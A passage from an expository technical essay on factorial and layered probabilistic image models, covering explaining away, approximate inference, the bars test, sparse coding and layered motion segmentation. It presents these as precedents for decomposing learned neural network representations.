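# Factorial and layered image models as precedents for decomposing learned representations

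## Hidden causes, and why they are hard to infer

Factorial and layered image models are probability models that explain an image as the combined result of several hidden causes, such as a cup, a book and the table behind them, each with its own position and appearance. Researchers in machine learning and computer vision have built such models since the late 1980s. Early models added up the causes' contributions at each pixel. Later ones put objects in layers, so that a near object hides whatever is behind it. Researchers designed both kinds to recover the parts that make up a set of unlabelled images.

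Researchers now attempt something similar with trained neural networks. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and researchers want to break those lists into meaningful parts, ideally with methods that come with proofs. Earlier work on images is useful here because the people who did it ran into many of the same difficulties, often on toy data for which they already knew the right answer.

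### One cause or several

In *A Comparison of Algorithms for Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Frey and Jojic (2003) trace the idea of inferring hidden causes to the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz. He conjectured that the brain learns how the components of a scene combine to produce what the eye receives, and that we see by working backwards from the result.

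In modern terms, what Helmholtz had in mind is a *generative model*: a probability model that specifies how hidden variables produce the observed data. The hidden variables are the *latent causes*, such as which object is present and where it is. To generate an image, one draws a value for each cause from its prior distribution and then draws the pixels given those values. Inference runs the other way. Given an image v, the task is to compute the *posterior*, which is the probability distribution over the causes h in the light of that image. Bayes' rule gives

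P(h | v) = P(h, v) / Σ P(h′, v),

where the sum runs over every possible setting h′ of the causes. Much of the trouble in this field comes from that sum.

A *mixture model* allows one cause per image, treating each image as a noisy copy of one template from a list. A *factorial model* allows several causes, which are independent before the image is observed and jointly produce it. Saund's *Unsupervised Learning of Mixtures of Multiple Causes in Binary Data* illustrates the difference with nine small pictures. Each has one black square on the left and one on the right, and each square independently takes one of three positions on its side. A mixture model needs nine templates, one per picture, while a factorial model needs six, three for each side. With ten positions on each side, the counts would grow to 100 and 20, and adding a third square with ten positions would make them 1,000 and 30.

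### Four ways to combine two causes

When an image has several causes, the model needs a *combination rule*, a function that combines their contributions to a pixel into one value. For example, two objects might cover the same pixel, the one in front with strength 0.6 and the one behind it with strength 0.7.

| Rule | Calculation | Value of the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.6 + 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Maximum | the larger of 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.7 |
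| Noisy-OR | 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.7) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.88 |
| Occlusion | the value of the object in front | 0.6 |

Under noisy-OR, each cause's strength is the probability that it turns the pixel on. The two causes act independently, and the pixel stays off only if both fail. Under the other rules, one can think of the strengths as brightness.

The sum is by far the most common choice. Lücke and Sahani (2008), in *Maximal Causes for Non-linear Component Extraction*, list principal components analysis, factor analysis, independent component analysis, sparse coding and non-negative matrix factorization among the methods that use it. But if the pixel's value is supposed to be the probability that it is black, the sum of 1.3 is impossible, because a probability can't exceed 1. Mousavi, Drefs and colleagues (2020), in *Maximal Causes for Exponential Family Observables*, give this problem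 as one reason for looking at other rules.

Occlusion is the correct physics for opaque objects, but unlike the other three rules, it requires the order of the objects in depth. Lücke and Sahani use the maximum, and they note that it always comes closer to the result of occlusion than the sum does. With non-negative strengths, the front object's value is at most the largest value, which is at most the sum, so the maximum lies between the result of occlusion and the sum. If all the objects are equally bright and the background is black, the maximum and occlusion agree exactly.

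The rule also affects how much we can infer about the causes from one pixel. If the causes add, a value of 1.3 could come from 0.6 and 0.7 or from 0.5 and 0.8. If the pixel takes the maximum, a value of 0.7 means the weaker cause could have any strength up to 0.7. If one object occludes another, the hidden object does not affect the pixel, so evidence about it has to come from other pixels or other images.

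### Explaining away

Independent causes usually become dependent once the image is observed. Suppose two independent causes are each present with probability 0.1, and a pixel is on exactly when at least one of them is present. The probability that the pixel is on is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Observing that it is on raises the probability of each cause from 0.1 to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If we then learn that the second cause is present, it fully accounts for the pixel, so the probability of the first falls back to 0.1. If we instead learn that the second is absent, the first must be present.

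*Explaining away* is a dependence between causes that arises when they compete to account for the same observation. A lecture slide titled *Explaining away* credits the idea to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) give an extreme example in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*. A house jumps, and the possible causes are an earthquake and a truck hitting the house. The prior odds against each are e¹⁰ to one, or roughly 22,000 to one. After the jump, one of the two has almost certainly happened, and supposing both would be wasteful.

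The effect also appears in models that give each cause a degree of activity instead of a probability. In *A Multiple Cause Mixture Model for Unsupervised Learning* (1995), Saund considers a three-pixel image (1, 1, 0) and a model whose only template is (1, 1, 1). If the template is active to degree m, the log-likelihood of the image is 2 log m + log(1 − m), which is highest at m = 2/3. Full activity would rule out the white third pixel. If the model also has a second template, (1, 1, 0), that template matches the image perfectly and becomes fully active, and the best activity for the first template drops to zero. So the activity of a cause in an image depends partly on the rest of the *dictionary*, the set of templates or directions from which the model builds each observation.

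### Why exact inference blows up

Explaining away means that one cannot infer the causes one at a time. Ghahramani, in *Factorial Learning and the EM Algorithm*, shows what this costs for a model with d causes, each of which takes one of k states, and a sum rule with Gaussian noise. The probability of an image y depends on the squared error

‖y − (W₁s₁ + W₂s₂ + … + W_d s_d)‖²,

where sᵢ indicates the state of cause i and Wᵢ contains its k templates. Multiplying out the square produces a cross term for every pair of causes. Before there is an image, those terms disappear when one integrates over all possible images, and the causes are independent. With a particular y in place they remain, and they tie each cause to all the others (except where two causes have templates that never overlap).

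Consider a model with d hidden causes, each of which has k possible states. Finding the probability that cause 1 is in a particular state requires summing over all settings of the other d − 1 causes, which is kᵈ⁻¹ terms. Doing this for every state of cause 1 takes kᵈ terms. One of Ghahramani's test sets contains images with three shapes, each in one of 16 positions. That gives 16³ = 4,096 combinations, which a computer can manage. Ten such shapes would give about a trillion combinations for each image at each round of learning.

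Structure in the model can remove part of this computation. Frey and Jojic study a small layered model that builds an image from a foreground and a background, both chosen from a library of J pictures, and a *mask* that marks which pixels belong to the foreground. With K pixels, the hidden variables have J² × 2ᴷ possible settings. But for any given pair of pictures, the mask at each pixel depends only on that pixel, so exact inference takes about J²K steps. This removes the factor of 2ᴷ but leaves J², which would become J³ with a third layer of the same kind.

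### Learning with an approximate posterior

In practice the model also has to learn the templates. Ghahramani describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the templates would be easy to fit if the causes of each image were known, but inferring the causes requires the templates. The *expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm* alternates between two steps. The E-step computes the posterior over the causes using the current templates, and the M-step refits the templates using that posterior. With an exact E-step, the probability of the data never goes down from one round to the next.

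When the exact E-step is too expensive, the usual move is to replace the posterior with a simpler distribution Q. The *free energy* measures how much this loses:

F(Q) = Σ Q(h) ln [Q(h) / P(h, v)] = D(Q ‖ P(h | v)) − ln P(v).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from the true posterior. It is never negative, so the free energy is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, −ln P(v), and the two are equal when Q equals the true posterior. (Lücke and Sahani define free energy with the opposite sign, which makes it a lower bound on the log-likelihood.) *Variational inference* means choosing the Q in a restricted family that has the lowest free energy. Hinton and colleagues find it comforting that learning still improves the bound even when the inference is wrong.

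The simplest family is *mean field*, which treats all the hidden variables as independent in Q. For the two-cause pixel, the exact posterior puts probability 0.47 on the first cause alone, 0.47 on the second alone and 0.05 on both, and its free energy is −ln 0.19, or 1.66. A mean-field Q cannot represent this posterior because the causes are not independent in it. If each cause had some chance of being absent, Q would give some probability to both being absent. That is impossible when the pixel is on, so the free energy would be infinite. The best mean-field Q therefore makes one cause certain and gives the other a probability of 0.1, with a free energy of −ln 0.1, or 2.30. Either cause can be the certain one, at the same free energy, and which one it is depends on where the optimization starts.

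*Structured variational inference* keeps some of the dependencies in Q, preferably those that add little computation. *Gibbs sampling* starts from a random setting and redraws one cause at a time, given the image and the current values of all the others. The settings it visits eventually follow the exact posterior, but this can take a very long time. In the two-cause example, the sampler can only get from "first alone" to "second alone" through "both", and each time it redraws the absent cause, it has a one in ten chance of moving to "both".

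Frey and Jojic tested how much the approximation matters by comparing several methods on 300 images that they had composed from five foreground objects and seven backgrounds. Most of the methods found all the pictures, although the amount of computation varied by two orders of magnitude. Exact EM mostly distinguished foregrounds from backgrounds. Mean field, which takes about JK steps instead of J²K, often confused them, and learned backgrounds with holes in their masks so that they could also serve as foregrounds. A structured version performed almost identically. The greediest method, which fixes each variable at its single most probable value, did not find all the pictures. Frey and Jojic attribute this to bad decisions in the early rounds, when the templates are still vague, from which the method does not recover. Near the end of learning, an approximation can be quite crude and still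 do little harm. In one run with another approximate method, belief propagation, foreground and background were still swapped in some images after 30 rounds, and two rounds of exact EM corrected this.

All of these methods start a new search for every image. *Amortised inference* instead trains a network to output an approximate posterior in a single pass, so most of the computation happens once, during training. The deep belief nets of Hinton and colleagues work similarly, using bottom-up "recognition" connections to compute a distribution over each hidden layer from the layer below, with the units in a layer treated as independent. This is fast, but explaining away makes accurate one-pass inference difficult, because the right activity for one cause depends on the activities of the others. Saund tried one-pass rules for his 1995 model and found the estimates so poor that learning failed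 to discover the causes. An iterative search worked and usually needed fewer than five steps.

### Fit, uniqueness and search

A model can fit the data perfectly and still have the wrong causes. Principal components analysis can rebuild Saund's nine pictures without error from an average picture and four templates, fewer than the six causes he was looking for. Four are enough because the three positions on each side vary around their average in only two directions. But as Saund points out, the four templates don't show that the left and right squares are independent. Reconstruction error alone therefore gives no reason to prefer his six causes.

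A model is *identifiable* if the distribution of the data determines the latent causes uniquely, up to harmless changes such as relabelling. The earlier single-pixel model is not identifiable. Two causes with probability 0.1 each turn the pixel on 19% of the time, but so do two causes with probabilities 0.05 and about 0.147, and so does one cause with probability 0.19. No amount of data about that one pixel could distinguish these cases. More pixels can help, since each cause then has its own pattern, and so can extra assumptions about the causes.

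Even if the causes are unique, an algorithm still has to find them. EM and its approximations at best reach a local minimum of the free energy, a point that no small change improves. Frey and Jojic describe a common one, in which some of the true pictures appear twice in the learned library while others merge into a blur. To make this less likely, they gave the model room for 14 pictures when there were only 12, ran each method from five random starting points and kept the best result. These are sensible precautions, but they don't guarantee success on another data set. A *recovery guarantee* is a proof that a stated algorithm finds the true causes in any data set that meets stated assumptions. It is only as useful as those assumptions are realistic. A proof of identifiability is not a recovery guarantee, because it may not show how to find the causes.

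The same questions arise for the activations of a trained neural network. For each input, the network computes a vector of numbers, its *learned representation*, and a researcher may suppose that each vector comes from a few latent causes out of a large dictionary. This amounts to a generative model, even if nobody writes it down as one, so it needs a combination rule. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a network that reconstructs activations as a sum of a few directions. Accurate reconstruction is evidence of fit, but a different dictionary might fit equally well, and even if only one dictionary is right, training might have missed it. The results are also harder to check than those of Saund and Ghahramani, who drew their squares and crosses themselves and could compare what their models had learned with what they had put in. Nobody has a list of the true causes of a language model's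 activations.

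## Learning several causes at once, 1961 to 1997

### Barlow's case for independent parts

The idea that perception should break its input into independent parts came from physiology. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) asked why nerve signals pass through relays on their way into the brain. The answer he discussed most was that the relays recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. He defined redundancy as the fraction of a channel's capacity that its messages leave unused.

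His smallest example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y, each of which either fires or doesn't. There are 24 reversible codes from the four possible inputs to the four possible outputs. To save impulses, the relay should give the commonest input the output with no impulses and the rarest input the output with two. Barlow considers a case where both inputs are infrequent and B hardly ever fires without A. With some made-up probabilities, the code looks like this:

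| Input | Probability | X fires | Y fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | no | no |
| A alone | 0.10 | yes | no |
| A and B | 0.09 | no | yes |
| B alone | 0.01 | yes | yes |

The average number of impulses falls from 0.29 to 0.21, and the outputs are almost independent. The inputs A and B fire together 9% of the time, whereas independent fibres with the same firing rates would do so only 1.9% of the time. The outputs X and Y fire together 1% of the time, close to the 1.1% expected if they were independent. X now signals that A and B differ, a relation that neither input carries by itself.

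Barlow (1989), in *Unsupervised Learning*, argued that independence helps an animal learn which events go with rewards and punishments. If the elements of its representation are independent, the animal can form associations with logical combinations of them as well as with single elements. The expected frequency of "X and Y" is then the product of two known frequencies, so the animal has a baseline for every combination without storing one for each.

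He also discussed *minimum entropy coding*, which means finding the reversible code that minimizes the sum of its outputs' individual entropies. That sum can't fall below the entropy of the whole message, and equals it only when the outputs are independent. In the example, the sum falls from 1.17 bits to 0.97, which is within a thousandth of a bit of the message's entropy.

Finding such a code is much harder with more inputs. Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989), in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, worked with the 7-bit code for keyboard characters, which has 128 possible states and so 128! reversible recodings, a number with 216 digits. They approximated the best recoding by repeatedly recoding small groups, such as pairs and triples. In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow argued that his original hypothesis had put too much weight on compression and on using few neurons, although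 he still thought redundancy was important.

Barlow's proposal concerns the code, not how hidden causes produce an image. A factorial generative model does specify how they produce it, and its causes are independent only before the image is observed. The two ideas are still compatible, because if the model is correct and one draws causes from the posterior for each of many images, the causes are independent of one another in the pooled draws, even though explaining away makes them dependent within each image.

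### The bars test

Peter Földiák built a network in 1990 to learn codes of this kind, and he designed a set of images that later researchers adopted as a benchmark. As Saund describes it, each image is an 8 × 8 grid with 16 possible lines, eight horizontal and eight vertical. Each line is black with probability 1/8, independently of the others, and a pixel where two black lines cross is black. Images have two black lines on average. The lines can combine in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways, so a mixture model would need tens of thousands of templates, while a factorial model needs 16.

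Nearly every image in the *bars test* can be made from only one set of lines; the exception is a completely black image. Any white pixel shows that its row and column are off. The other pixels in that column then show which rows are on, and the other pixels in that row show which columns are on. So anyone can check a learned dictionary against the 16 true lines by eye.

Akira Date (2007), in the lecture notes *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)*, sets out the equations of Földiák's network. It has an input for each pixel and, for the lines, 16 output units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, loses some activity to inhibition from the other active units, and fires if the result is above its threshold. Three rules then adjust the network after each image:

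- The weight from pixel j to unit i changes by β yᵢ(xⱼ − qᵢⱼ), where yᵢ is the unit's activity, xⱼ is the pixel and qᵢⱼ is the current weight. A unit that fires therefore moves its weights towards the current image.
- The inhibition between units i and j grows by α(yᵢyⱼ − p²), so units that fire together too often push each other apart.
- The threshold of unit i grows by γ(yᵢ − p), which keeps its average activity near a chosen level p.

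The constants α, β and γ set the speed of learning. When the changes average out to zero, each unit fires a fraction p of the time and each pair fires together a fraction p² of the time, as two independent units would. This is weaker than full independence because the rules don't constrain groups of three or more units. With p = 1/2, for example, a third unit could fire exactly when the first two differ, and each pair would still fire together a quarter of the time.

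Choosing the level p also means assuming how often each cause appears in the images. A value of 1/8 suits Földiák's lines because each line appears in an eighth of the images. With other data, someone would have to know how common the causes are before identifying them.

### Describing an image in as few bits as possible

Hinton and Zemel, in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, found a way to train a network with several causes that uses a single cost. They imagine a sender who has to transmit a set of images to a receiver. For each image, the sender transmits a code, which tells the receiver which templates to use, and then the errors that remain after the receiver has rebuilt the image from those templates. A code with prior probability π costs −log π bits. The errors cost an amount that grows with their squared size, if both sides assume that they are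 Gaussian. The sum of the two costs is the *energy* E of the code. (The sender also has to transmit the templates, but Hinton and Zemel ignore this cost on the grounds that it is negligible for a large enough data set.)

Hinton and Zemel show that a sender who chooses at random between codes for an image can use fewer bits than one who always chooses the code with the lowest energy. Suppose two codes for an image each take 10 bits to send. The sender is already transmitting a long string of random bits for some other purpose, and uses one of those bits to choose between the codes. Once all the images have arrived, the receiver runs the same learning algorithm as the sender, works out the probabilities with which the sender chose each code, and recovers the random bit from the choice. The sender no longer has to transmit that bit separately, so the image adds only 9 bits to the total.

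In general, if the sender uses code i with probability pᵢ, the net cost is

F = Σ pᵢEᵢ − H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the choice. Since the energy is the negative log of the joint probability of code and image, this is the free energy of the previous section measured in bits, apart from a constant for the precision of the pixel values. If the pᵢ differ from the posterior probabilities of the codes, the sender wastes some bits but can still transmit the images.

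A *vector quantizer* represents each image with a single template chosen from a list. Hinton and Zemel use several quantizers and add the chosen templates, which Ghahramani calls the *cooperative vector quantizer*. With d quantizers of m templates each, there are mᵈ codes. To avoid searching all of them, Hinton and Zemel train a feed-forward network to output a separate set of probabilities for each quantizer. This is amortised inference with a factorised posterior. Because the templates add, the expected squared error at a pixel is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance from each quantizer's random choice, so the loss can be computed exactly without sampling.

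The factorised posterior is usually wrong, and Hinton and Zemel point out that the wasted bits push the templates towards values for which the true posterior is nearly factorial. Training therefore favours dictionaries that need little explaining away, even if another dictionary would fit slightly better with exact inference.

They demonstrated the method on 200 images of smooth curves, each 8 × 12 pixels. Each curve passed through five control points at fixed horizontal positions and random heights. On new images, a network with four quantizers of six templates each needed about 25 bits, 18 for the errors and 7 for the code. A single quantizer with the same 24 templates needed 40 bits, 36 for the errors and 4 for the code. Four quantizers each trained on its own vertical slice of the image needed 5 bits more than the four cooperating ones, because they couldn't blend neighbouring pieces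 of the curve.

The cooperative network gave a clearly shorter description, but it did not recover the variables that generated the curves. Each quantizer learned the height of the segment between two neighbouring control points. Each curve has five independent control points but only four segments, and neighbouring segments share a control point, so their heights are correlated. A different number of quantizers might have changed this. The description length alone would not have revealed the mismatch, which is visible only because Hinton and Zemel made the curves themselves.

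### Ghahramani's EM version

Ghahramani kept the cooperative vector quantizer but replaced gradient descent with the EM algorithm. In this model, described in the previous section, an image y is a sum of templates plus Gaussian noise. Each of the d causes has its own quantizer, with one template for each of its k states.

Refitting the templates is the easy step. Ghahramani treats it as a linear regression from the quantizers' picks to the pixels. Because the picks are uncertain, the regression uses the posterior probability that each template is in use, and that each pair of templates from different quantizers is in use together. Solving a single linear system then gives the best templates.

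Exact inference for N images takes on the order of N × kᵈ steps, so Ghahramani replaces it with Gibbs sampling or mean field. Each Gibbs redraw takes only k steps, one for each template the quantizer could pick. In mean field, quantizer i uses its template wᵢⱼ with probability mᵢⱼ, independently of the other quantizers. Minimising the free energy over such distributions gives

mᵢⱼ ∝ exp(−½ ‖y − (average contribution of the other quantizers) − wᵢⱼ‖²),

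assuming unit noise and equal priors. So each quantizer subtracts what the others already explain on average and compares its own templates with what is left. Updating the quantizers in turn repeats this until the probabilities settle.

Ghahramani also shows why mean field is safer here than in a Boltzmann machine, an earlier type of network that also defines probabilities through an energy function. In both, the negative log-likelihood of an image is the difference between two free energies, one with the image fixed and one with the image free to vary. Mean field gives an upper bound on each, but the difference between the bounds need not be an upper bound on the true difference. If the true values are 5 and 3 and the bounds are 5.5 and 4.5, the estimated difference is 1, which is below the true difference of 2. In the vector quantizer, the second free energy is constant because it comes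 from integrating a Gaussian over every possible image, and the integral is the same wherever the templates put the centre. Only the first free energy needs approximating, so the mean-field cost is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood.

Ghahramani's first experiment used 160 greyscale images of 4 × 4 pixels, each containing one horizontal and one vertical line. With two quantizers of four templates each, both approximate methods converged after about a dozen rounds. One quantizer came to represent the horizontal lines and the other the vertical lines. He then varied the amount of computation in the inference step, averaging over 10 runs per setting, and found that three Gibbs samples per quantizer were enough to reach the best performance. A single mean-field update also did surprisingly well.

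The lines are an unusually easy case for both methods. The cross terms that tie causes together depend on how much their templates overlap, and every horizontal line overlaps every vertical line in exactly one pixel. The cross term is therefore the same for all 16 combinations, so with the correct templates the exact posterior is a product of two independent parts, and mean field loses no accuracy. It could still have gone wrong earlier in training, but the experiment provides little evidence of how well it works when the final causes compete.

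The templates are also not unique, although their sums are. Adding any picture to all four horizontal templates and subtracting it from all four vertical ones leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The same ambiguity exists in any model that always adds exactly one template from each of several lists.

The second, harder experiment used the three-shape images from the previous section, which combine a cross, a diagonal line and an empty square in a 6 × 6 grid. Ghahramani trained on 300 of the 4,096 possible images. After 30 rounds with five Gibbs samples each, one quantizer mostly represented diagonals, one squares and one crosses. This solution only approximates the true causes, and he does not report how often training reached it.

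Each quantizer had 16 templates, one for each position, and nothing in the model connected them, so learning about a cross in the top left corner didn't help the network recognise one anywhere else. With 300 images, each shape appeared in each position about 19 times on average, which seems to have been roughly enough for 36 pixels. But a shape of 3 × 3 pixels has 98² = 9,604 possible positions in an image of 100 × 100, and the model would need a separate template for each.

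### Causes that persist over time

Ghahramani noted that his framework could be extended to sequences, and Ghahramani and Jordan (1995) extended it in *Factorial Hidden Markov Models*. An ordinary hidden Markov model describes a sequence with one hidden state, which changes from step to step with fixed probabilities and determines the distribution of each observation. A *factorial hidden Markov model* has several hidden states, each following its own chain, and each observation depends on all of them. This can require far fewer parameters. Ten on/off causes have 1,024 joint states, so an ordinary model needs a transition table with 1,024² entries, about a million, while ten separate chains need ten tables of four entries each.

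The chains evolve independently but become dependent given an observation, as the causes of a single image do. Ghahramani and Jordan found that this dependence made the exact inference step intractable. They concluded from experiments on a set of problems that Gibbs sampling and mean field were both workable substitutes.

For sequences, Ghahramani and Jordan developed an intermediate option in the 1997 journal version. Full mean field removes every dependence, including those between a cause's successive states. A structured approximation keeps each cause's chain of states intact and removes only the dependences between chains. For M chains with K states each, exact inference takes on the order of M × Kᴹ⁺¹ operations per time step, while one sweep of the structured approximation takes M × K². With ten on/off chains, those figures are 20,480 and 40, although the approximation needs several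 sweeps. They compared it with exact inference, Gibbs sampling and full mean field, and found the approximations accurate and efficient. They also used it to model Bach's chorales, where the factorial model captured structure that an ordinary hidden Markov model did not.

### Changing the combination rule

The models of Hinton and Zemel and of Ghahramani add up their causes. On the bars test, this is wrong wherever two lines cross, because the sum is 2 but the pixel is 1. The number of errors grows with the number of lines. Földiák's images contain an average of one horizontal and one vertical line, so the correct templates mispredict about one pixel in 64. Saund also tried images where each line appears with probability 0.625. These contain five horizontal and five vertical lines on average, so the correct templates would mispredict 25 pixels in 64.

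Saund replaced the sum with a soft version of logical OR. If cause k is active to degree mₖ and would turn pixel j on with strength cⱼₖ, the prediction for the pixel is

rⱼ = 1 − (1 − m₁cⱼ₁)(1 − m₂cⱼ₂)(1 − m₃cⱼ₃)…,

which is the noisy-OR rule with degrees of activity. Two lines can cross under this rule without any error. His model found all 16 lines in Földiák's images, and it also found them from 2,000 images of the denser kind. The dense images are a hard test, since about 5% of them are completely black and therefore contain almost no information about individual lines.

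Saund used this result to argue for making assumptions about how the lines combine rather than how many are present. Földiák's network and an earlier model of Zemel's found the lines by penalising codes in which many units were active. That is reasonable when each line is rare, but not when most lines are present in most images. Saund's rule works in both cases because the lines combine in the same way.

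His second objection to sums was that they let errors cancel. If one cause wrongly predicts black at a pixel and another predicts white with the same strength, the total is zero and the cost doesn't reflect the disagreement. Training therefore does little to stop a cause from making predictions at pixels it has no information about. (Non-negative matrix factorization later addressed this by forbidding negative contributions.) For data in which causes can turn pixels either black or white, Saund proposed a voting rule. He codes black as +1 and white as −1, and divides the net vote by the total strength of all votes. Two full votes for black and one for white give (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3, whereas a sum would give 1. If the pixel is black, a prediction of 1/3 scores only 0.42 of a possible 1 bit under his measure. It scores the full bit only if the cause that voted for white abstains.

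With this rule, the model separated the left and right squares in his nine pictures after seven rounds of training. It also separated them when he randomly flipped 10% of the pixels. To avoid poor local optima, he recommended starting with a single cause and repeatedly splitting whichever cause is responsible for the most error. Computing the exact voting rule takes time exponential in the number of causes, so he had to approximate it.

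Dayan and Zemel (1995), in *Competition and Multiple Cause Models*, argued that causes should compete more than they do under noisy-OR. In the *mixture of experts* architecture, at the other extreme, exactly one cause generates each output. Their rule lies between the two, and they report that it worked well in simulations.

An intermediate rule assumes that the causes act independently, as in noisy-OR, but rules out the cases where more than one of them turns the pixel on. With strengths of 0.6 and 0.7, the probability that exactly one succeeds is 0.46 and the probability that neither does is 0.12. The pixel is then on with probability 0.46/(0.46 + 0.12), or about 0.79, compared with 0.88 under noisy-OR and 0.7 under the maximum. The difference matters in the middle of training, when the templates are still vague. If two templates both cover a pixel with strength 0.7, noisy-OR gives a probability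 of 0.91 that it is on, so the model scores well even though the pixel belongs to only one of them. The intermediate rule gives 0.82, so the score can improve more if one template comes to account for the pixel completely. Lücke and Sahani later took this idea to its limit with their maximum rule.

### Training a network to guess the causes

Saund ran a separate search for the causes of each image, after one-pass estimates had proved too inaccurate. Hinton and his colleagues kept looking for a network that could estimate the causes quickly. In 1995 Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel introduced the *Helmholtz machine*, which pairs a generative model with a recognition network that estimates the causes. The same year, Hinton, Dayan, Frey and Neal published the *wake-sleep algorithm*, a simple way to train such a pair, in *Science*. *Geoffrey E. Hinton's Publications*, a list of his papers by subject,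 includes both papers and the 1994 paper on description length under "Helmholtz Machines".

In the algorithm's wake phase, the recognition network estimates the causes of a real image, and the algorithm adjusts the generative model to make that image more probable given those causes. In the sleep phase, the generative model produces an image from randomly drawn causes. Because these causes are known, the algorithm can train the recognition network to predict them from the image, as in ordinary supervised learning. Neither phase needs a search, and the method works with many layers of hidden causes.

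The weakness is in the sleep phase. A recognition network that treats the causes as independent learns from this phase how often each cause is present in images of a given kind. For the two-cause pixel in the previous section, it would assign each cause a probability of 0.53, and about 22% of its samples would have both causes absent, which is impossible. Mean field picks one of the causes, so it is overconfident but never produces an impossible explanation.

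The two methods differ because they measure the distance between distributions in opposite directions. Mean field minimises D(Q ‖ P), which heavily penalises explanations that the true posterior rules out. The sleep phase minimises D(P ‖ Q), which penalises missing a possible explanation and is more tolerant of including impossible ones. As a result, the sleep phase can increase the free energy that the wake phase reduces, so the combined procedure is not guaranteed to improve the bound. The recognition network also trains on images the model generates, which look nothing like real ones early in training.

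### Sparse codes for natural images

All of these tests used images whose causes the researcher had chosen. Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied similar ideas to photographs of natural scenes in 1996. Their method, *sparse coding*, describes a small patch of an image x as a weighted sum of templates φᵢ with activities aᵢ, and minimises

‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ),

where S is a penalty that grows with the size of the activity, such as |aᵢ|, and λ sets its importance. For each patch, the algorithm searches for the best activities given the current templates. It then adjusts the templates slightly to reduce the remaining error. The templates need a limit on their length, since otherwise doubling every template and halving every activity would lower the penalty for free.

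To see the penalty's effect, suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and a diagonal template of length one, (0.71, 0.71), and the patch is (1, 1). The first two templates together reconstruct the patch perfectly with a total activity of 2. The diagonal template alone also does so, with an activity of 1.41, so minimizing the penalty selects it.

Olshausen interpreted this cost as a factorial generative model in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (1996). The squared error corresponds to Gaussian noise, as in Ghahramani's model, and the penalty corresponds to a prior under which the activities are independent and usually close to zero. The search for the best activities finds the single most probable set of causes for each patch and ignores the uncertainty that Ghahramani's inference step is meant to keep.

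The shape of the prior over causes affects whether the data can identify the templates. *A Unifying Review of Linear Gaussian Models* (Roweis and Ghahramani, 1999) shows that factor analysis, principal components analysis and several other methods are variations on one basic generative model. When the causes in such a model are continuous and Gaussian, the data can't identify the templates. Independent Gaussian causes of equal variance have the same distribution after any rotation, so rotating the templates to match leaves the distribution of the images unchanged. A sparse prior lacks this symmetry, so it can favour one set of templates over a rotated one. Independent component analysis relies on the same asymmetry.

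Földiák also thought sparse codes had practical advantages for a brain. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* compares them with local codes, which use a separate unit for each item, and dense codes, which activate many units for each item. Local codes allow very fast learning but can represent few items and don't generalise. Dense codes can represent far more items, but learning is slow and a network can hold only one item at a time without confusion. Sparse codes fall between the two in most respects, and they let a network hold several items at once.

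Olshausen and Field's algorithm, trained on natural scenes, learned templates that look like short edges and stripes, each at a particular position, angle and scale. They resemble the patterns that many cells in the visual cortex respond to. In a Cambridge thesis, Harpur (1997) obtained similar templates from a different network that he trained on patches of 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 pixels. His templates closely matched Gabor functions, striped patterns that fade towards the edges, which physiologists had already used to describe such cells.

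This agreement is good evidence that natural images can be described efficiently as sums of edges, but weaker evidence that edges are the causes of those images, because no one has a list of a photograph's true causes to compare them with. The resemblance to cortical cells is a different kind of check from the bars test. Harpur considered fully independent representations extremely hard to achieve in most real situations.

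Most objects are opaque, so a photograph is also not formed by adding edges together. Harpur modified his network to account for occlusion by giving each object a depth, and tried it on images of overlapping squares. An edge template can mark where two surfaces meet, but not which surface is in front or how far the hidden one continues behind it.

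## Images as layers, 1994 to 2001

A model that adds up its parts has no good template for an opaque object. If a tree trunk with brightness 0.3 stands in front of a wall with brightness 0.8, the pixel should be 0.3, but the sum is 1.1. A trunk template of −0.5 would correct this, but in front of a hedge with brightness 0.2, the template would have to be +0.1. The correct additive template depends on what is behind the trunk, so it changes whenever the trunk or the camera moves.

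Vision researchers avoided this problem by treating an image as a stack of flat layers, in which a near layer replaces the pixels behind it. Traditional animators worked this way, painting a background once and laying characters over it on sheets of clear celluloid.

### Grouping pixels by their motion

Wang and Adelson (1994), in *Representing Moving Images with Layers*, describe each layer with three maps. An intensity map contains the layer's brightness at each point, an alpha map contains its opacity, and a velocity map describes how the layer moves. If layer E₁ lies over background E₀ and has opacity α, the image is

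I = (1 − α)E₀ + αE₁.

For the trunk, α is 1, so the pixel is 0.3 whatever the background. Repeating the same equation adds more layers on top.

Wang and Adelson point out that it is easy to produce a video from its layers but hard to find the layers from a video, because many sets of layers produce the same video. In the extreme case, a single layer can reproduce any video if an error signal corrects it in every frame. To choose between decompositions, they assumed that regions with a common motion probably belong to the same surface. They restricted the motions to *affine* ones, in which velocity is a linear function of position:

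Vx = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y and Vy = b₀ + b₁x + b₂y.

These six numbers cover shifts, rotations, changes of scale and shears.

Standard methods for estimating motion smooth the velocities of neighbouring pixels, which causes errors at the edges of objects. If a tree moves left by three pixels per frame and the houses behind it move by one, smoothing produces velocities of about two along the tree's edge, although nothing in the scene moves at that speed. Wang and Adelson started from such estimates and cleaned them up as follows:

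1. Cut the frame into small squares and fit an affine motion to the velocities in each one. Discard the poor fits, many of which come from squares that contain an edge.
2. Cluster the remaining motions, so that squares on the same object contribute to a single motion.
3. Assign each pixel to the motion that best predicts its velocity, leaving it unassigned if the error is more than one pixel.
4. Refit each motion to its new region, and repeat until few pixels change region.

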